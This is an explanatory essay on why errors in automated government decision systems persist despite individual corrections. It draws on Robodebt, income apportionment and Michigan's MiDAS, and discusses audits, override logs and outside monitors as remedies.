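Suppose again that the rules place everyone with 40 points or more on level 4, but a programmer has written "more than 40". If the program makes 200,000 decisions a year, 2,000 people score exactly 40, and 0.5 per cent of them ask for a review, the department receives ten requests that involve the fault.

Officials could handle all ten cases perfectly without fixing the fault. The ten people who asked would move to level 4, and the other 1,990 would stay on level 3. The following year, the program would put about 2,000 more people on the wrong level.

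The officials might never notice that the ten requests are connected. If the department receives 1,000 requests a year and six officials share them, each sees one or two of the ten, probably months apart. The grounds for an override can also hide the connection. An official who may act only in "extenuating circumstances" has to record what is unusual about each person, so they would record a recent fall in one file and the death of a husband in another, and would not need to mention the 40 points in either.

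A single request can reveal a systemic error if the official asks why the program went wrong. She could search the database for everyone on level 3 with 40 points and find all 2,000. This is easier with fixed rules than with human decision-makers, because software repeats a mistake exactly. But an official with 11 minutes for each request is unlikely to look for the cause, and may not have access to other people's files.

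### How many files does an audit need?

An audit of randomly chosen files doesn't depend on anyone complaining. In the example, the fault affects 1 per cent of files, so each file has a 99 per cent chance of being unaffected. The chance of finding at least one affected file among n files is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 299 files, that comes to 95 per cent. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 299 files would also be enough for a program making two million decisions a year.

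This assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. The table gives the number of files needed for the same 95 per cent chance, with and without that assumption.

| Share of files affected | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An auditor who only reads files will miss some errors. Comparing scores with the written rules would show that 40 points should lead to level 4. But if the rules underrate dementia, every file would pass. To find that fault, clinicians would have to visit people and judge their needs without knowing the program's result. At three hours a visit, 299 visits would take about 900 hours, or roughly half a person's working year.

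The auditor also has to recognise a pattern. A sample of 299 files contains only about three affected files on average, and three wrong levels can look like isolated mistakes. After a first audit, the auditor may therefore know that something is wrong but not what it is.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

The Robodebt scheme had a systemic error that outlasted many individual corrections. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the royal commission's overview of the scheme, which began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019.

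Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If they did not respond, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. This method, called income averaging, needed only simple arithmetic and no artificial intelligence.

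In an invented example, a man earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and receives benefits for the other 13, during which he truthfully declares no income. His employer reports 13,000 dollars for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each fortnight he was out of work. It claims back part of his benefits and can add a 10 per cent penalty. But he owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight.

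Many people never answered the letters, some of which went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Some who did answer confirmed the employer's total because it was correct for the year, without warning that their answer would create a debt. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

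From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the final total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

### The tribunal's rulings changed only single debts

Carney, a law professor who used to sit on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against averaged debts in 2017. He calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions, or about 400 of the 794,000, reached the tribunal.

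In several of these cases, tribunal members held that an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in each case, obtained other evidence about that person's income, and kept averaging everyone else's. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought the decisions were wrong, but The Canberra Times reports that an appeal would have made the cases public. First-tier decisions were not published, so a person with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn that others had won.

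The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is about 33 per employee. Her staff had other work, but nobody needed to study every decision in full. If someone had recorded why the department lost each case, the same reason would have kept appearing.

The department did not tag Robodebt cases. Carney writes that when staff counted the tribunal cases for the royal commission, they had to search files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Nobody could do the same for internal reviews, so the number of people who complained to the department and went no further remains unknown.

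### What senior officials knew

Robodebt is also a test of whether senior officials correct errors, because warnings reached them before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to two ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

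By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Social Services instead obtained an opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case to support this.

The then Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and asked Social Services about its earlier legal advice. Senior officials falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system calculated accurate debts from the available information. Ministers and officials then cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

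Outside solicitors gave Social Services a draft opinion in August 2018 that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Nobody finalised it or acted on it. The government also commissioned the consultancy PwC to report on the scheme, but never took delivery of the critical report it prepared.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The Commission did not refer the two for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

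Cabinet had the power to stop the scheme but not the full facts. Several senior officials had been close enough to the legal warnings to raise the alarm. Two people misled others, but that does not fully explain the failure, because no one had to lie for the legal opinion to go unfinished or the tribunal decisions to go unread. The government had also promised savings, and expected the package that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, so any official who questioned averaging was also questioning the budget.

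### What ended Robodebt

Two welfare recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department chose to recalculate her debt to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend the method and obtain a ruling. This fully corrected Masterton's case but delayed a judgment that could have helped everyone else.

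The lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who rejected averaging in September 2019. On 19 November, the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer base debts solely on averaged income. About five years after the first legal warning, the government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

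The government later refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at 1.751 billion dollars, slightly more than the savings the government had hoped for. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

A minister stopped the scheme for everyone at once, which no tribunal member or compliance officer could have done. But the government acted only after outsiders had forced the legal question into court.

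### A mistake that lasted 17 years

Another error in Australian welfare payments lasted much longer. A payslip often covers parts of two benefit fortnights, and from about 2003 the agency that pays benefits divided the income between them in a way the law did not allow. This practice, known as income apportionment, counted some people's pay in the wrong fortnight. It came from a misreading of the law, so even an accurate calculation could produce an unlawful result.

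AAP's *Welfare debts miscalculated by federal departments* reports that Anderson, the current Ombudsman, distinguished the practice from Robodebt, which had gone ahead without the necessary changes to the law. The unlawful apportionment ended on 7 December 2020, when Parliament's new rules for assessing income took effect. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment*, Services Australia and Social Services told his office about the error in February 2023, about 20 years after it began.

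By then, Services Australia had identified about 100,000 cases that might be affected. In August 2023 the agencies still didn't know the full scale of the problem, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025* attributes the delay in a remedy to long waits for legal advice. In December, The New Daily (2023) reported that Services Australia had paused its review of about 20,000 debts while it waited for that advice. People who had already sought a correction had to wait because the agency hadn't decided how to handle the affected cases as a group.

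A single case did eventually have a wider effect. In 2024 a senior tribunal panel ruled that the agency had allocated one person's income incorrectly, and Carney says officials were reasonably quick to suspend recovery of the debts it covered. The panel included the tribunal's president and the ruling was public, so the department could not treat it as a private dispute about one debt.

### Michigan's false accusations of fraud

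In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. By August 2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). People the agency found to have committed fraud faced penalties of up to four times the money they had received.

The agency and the US Department of Labor later reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 others. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment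 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Faulty data seems to have been one cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing a major problem with importing data into the system, which often accused people based on incomplete information.

Outsiders again did much to expose the fault. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, who advocated for claimants and later became the agency's director. A lawyer, Jennifer Lord, sued in 2015 on behalf of people wrongly accused. The state's auditor general was also examining the system, and as the auditor's report approached, the agency began having staff check fraud findings before issuing them, according to Boing Boing (2016). By then, the fully automated process had run for almost two years. The people who sued waited nearly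 nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

The results of appeals had been a clear warning. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the auditor's finding that only 8 per cent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That implies an error rate of 92 per cent, almost the same as the 93 per cent in the later review. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the two figures need not have matched. But an agency that loses nine appeals in ten should examine its program, however few people appeal. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so some could not appeal in time.

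### What only senior officials can do

An assessor who overrides a thousand wrong automated decisions leaves the rule that produced them in force for the next applicant. Only senior officials and ministers can suspend a program, rewrite its rules or order staff to reopen a whole class of decisions. For example, the head of Australia's employment department paused automated benefit cancellations in July 2024, which protected people who had never complained.

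The best argument for involving senior officials in corrections is that the people who can repair the system would see its failures for themselves, instead of relying on quarterly reports that can omit them. A departmental head who has personally corrected the same mistake in three cases may be quicker to fix its cause than one who has read about it in a memo.

A reserved override gives senior officials a poor sample of cases. In the earlier example, the official would see ten affected cases among 1,000 requests, and fewer if delegates referred only those that seemed exceptional. A fault that affects thousands of people in the same way produces typical cases, which those delegates would not refer.

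Senior officials can learn about a pattern without deciding the individual cases. They would need to know how many decisions reviewers had changed, what had gone wrong in each, and how many other people had the same combination of facts. They would also need to see the requests staff refused and the legal advice they found unwelcome. On legal advice, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agencies either finalise drafts within three months or record why they had not.

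### Logs, groups and reopened cases

A log of overrides is the easiest way to pool corrections, as long as it records causes in searchable form. A reader would find the programmer's mistake after two or three entries like "Score 40, should be level 4", but would never find it from entries like "client's circumstances reconsidered". The Aged Care Act requires override totals in the annual report, but these could all be correct without anyone learning why the program had failed.

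*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration began to record the reasons for its decisions in disability cases as structured data. Staff could then see which mistakes recurred and give feedback to the judges who made them. Ray helped to run this work, so his favourable account is partly an assessment of his own project.

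Comparing error rates between groups can reveal a fault with far fewer files than a general audit. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 people have dementia and live alone, and the program puts half of them on the wrong level. An auditor who picked files from that group would need only five for a 97 per cent chance of including an affected one. But the auditor has to know which group to check. Even a few complaints are useful for this, and the Ombudsman has criticised the aged care department for using them too little.

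An agency that finds a fault still has to correct the decisions already made. Section 582 lets the System Governor correct a whole class of levels but does not require it. A legislature could require an agency that changes a decision to search for others with the same fault and reopen them.

Agencies will object that this makes old decisions uncertain and creates a great deal of work. How much work depends on the fault. Staff could use a computer to find the people with 40 points and correct their levels with little further inquiry. A mistake in judging dementia might require 2,000 new assessments. At three hours each, these would take 6,000 hours, or between three and four years' work for one person. Handling 2,000 separate disputes would take even more work, and most of those disputes would never arise because the people affected do not know about the mistake.

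The duty would also have to cover people who benefited from a fault. If correcting a class of cases meant cutting these people's funding without warning, an assessor might hesitate to report the fault. A law could let the recipients keep their current funding until their next assessment.

### Quality review and appeals

Random review has not always worked well. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues studied quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges decide claims for veterans' benefits. Reviewers checked a random sample of draft decisions and sent those with serious errors back to the judge.

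The board reported that more than 90 per cent of its decisions were accurate, yet the court that heard appeals from the board found fault with most of the decisions that reached it. Part of the gap arises because veterans and their lawyers mainly appeal decisions that look weak. The board chose files for quality review at random, so the researchers could compare reviewed decisions with similar unreviewed ones. Quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the decisions.

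The researchers blamed the program's design. Reviewers used a lenient definition of error, which helped the board report good results but did little to prevent the mistakes that the court later found. Any agency that audits itself can check thousands of files without finding a serious problem if its reviewers use a lower standard than the courts. Australia's employment department similarly missed problems with its automated cancellations.

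Nobody appeals against a level that is too high, so only quality review can show whether a program is too generous as well as too strict. An agency needs figures on both kinds of error before it can say whether its rules are wrong or merely unpopular with those who lose.

### An outside monitor

An outside monitor, which the royal commission asked the government to consider, would have less reason than the agency to protect a program's promised savings. It could also apply the courts' reading of the law instead of the agency's.

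Robodebt shows how an outside check can fail. The Ombudsman was independent, but in 2017 he relied on information from the departments he was investigating, and his mistaken approval helped the scheme continue. A monitor would need the power to demand original legal advice and run test cases through the program. A test case based on the man who worked for half the year would have quickly exposed the problem with averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the royal commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

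The recommendations on automation itself have made less progress. The royal commission wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Chaney (2026), a member of the federal Parliament, found in March in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that there was still no mandatory framework across government, although a public consultation had ended in January 2025. She also pointed out that the government's binding policy on artificial intelligence excludes rules-based systems, so it would not have applied to Robodebt.

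From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose that they use programs to make significant decisions with personal information. According to Carney, they will not have to explain how the programs work.

The president of the new Administrative Review Tribunal can refer systemic problems to ministers, department heads or the revived Administrative Review Council, and an agency has three months to report what it has done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned income apportionment, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney thinks the new powers are a considerable improvement but doubts they are enough, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal.

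The disability scheme may make such problems harder to find. In a June 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026), Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and his colleague Sarah Sacher criticised the bill to automate the scheme's decisions, writing that it would remove the usual internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions and let the agency's chief executive intervene at will instead. The government's list of Senate amendments in August did not mention automation, so this part of the bill may well have become law. If it did, the agency will lose regular second opinions on its program's results and will need audits to replace them.
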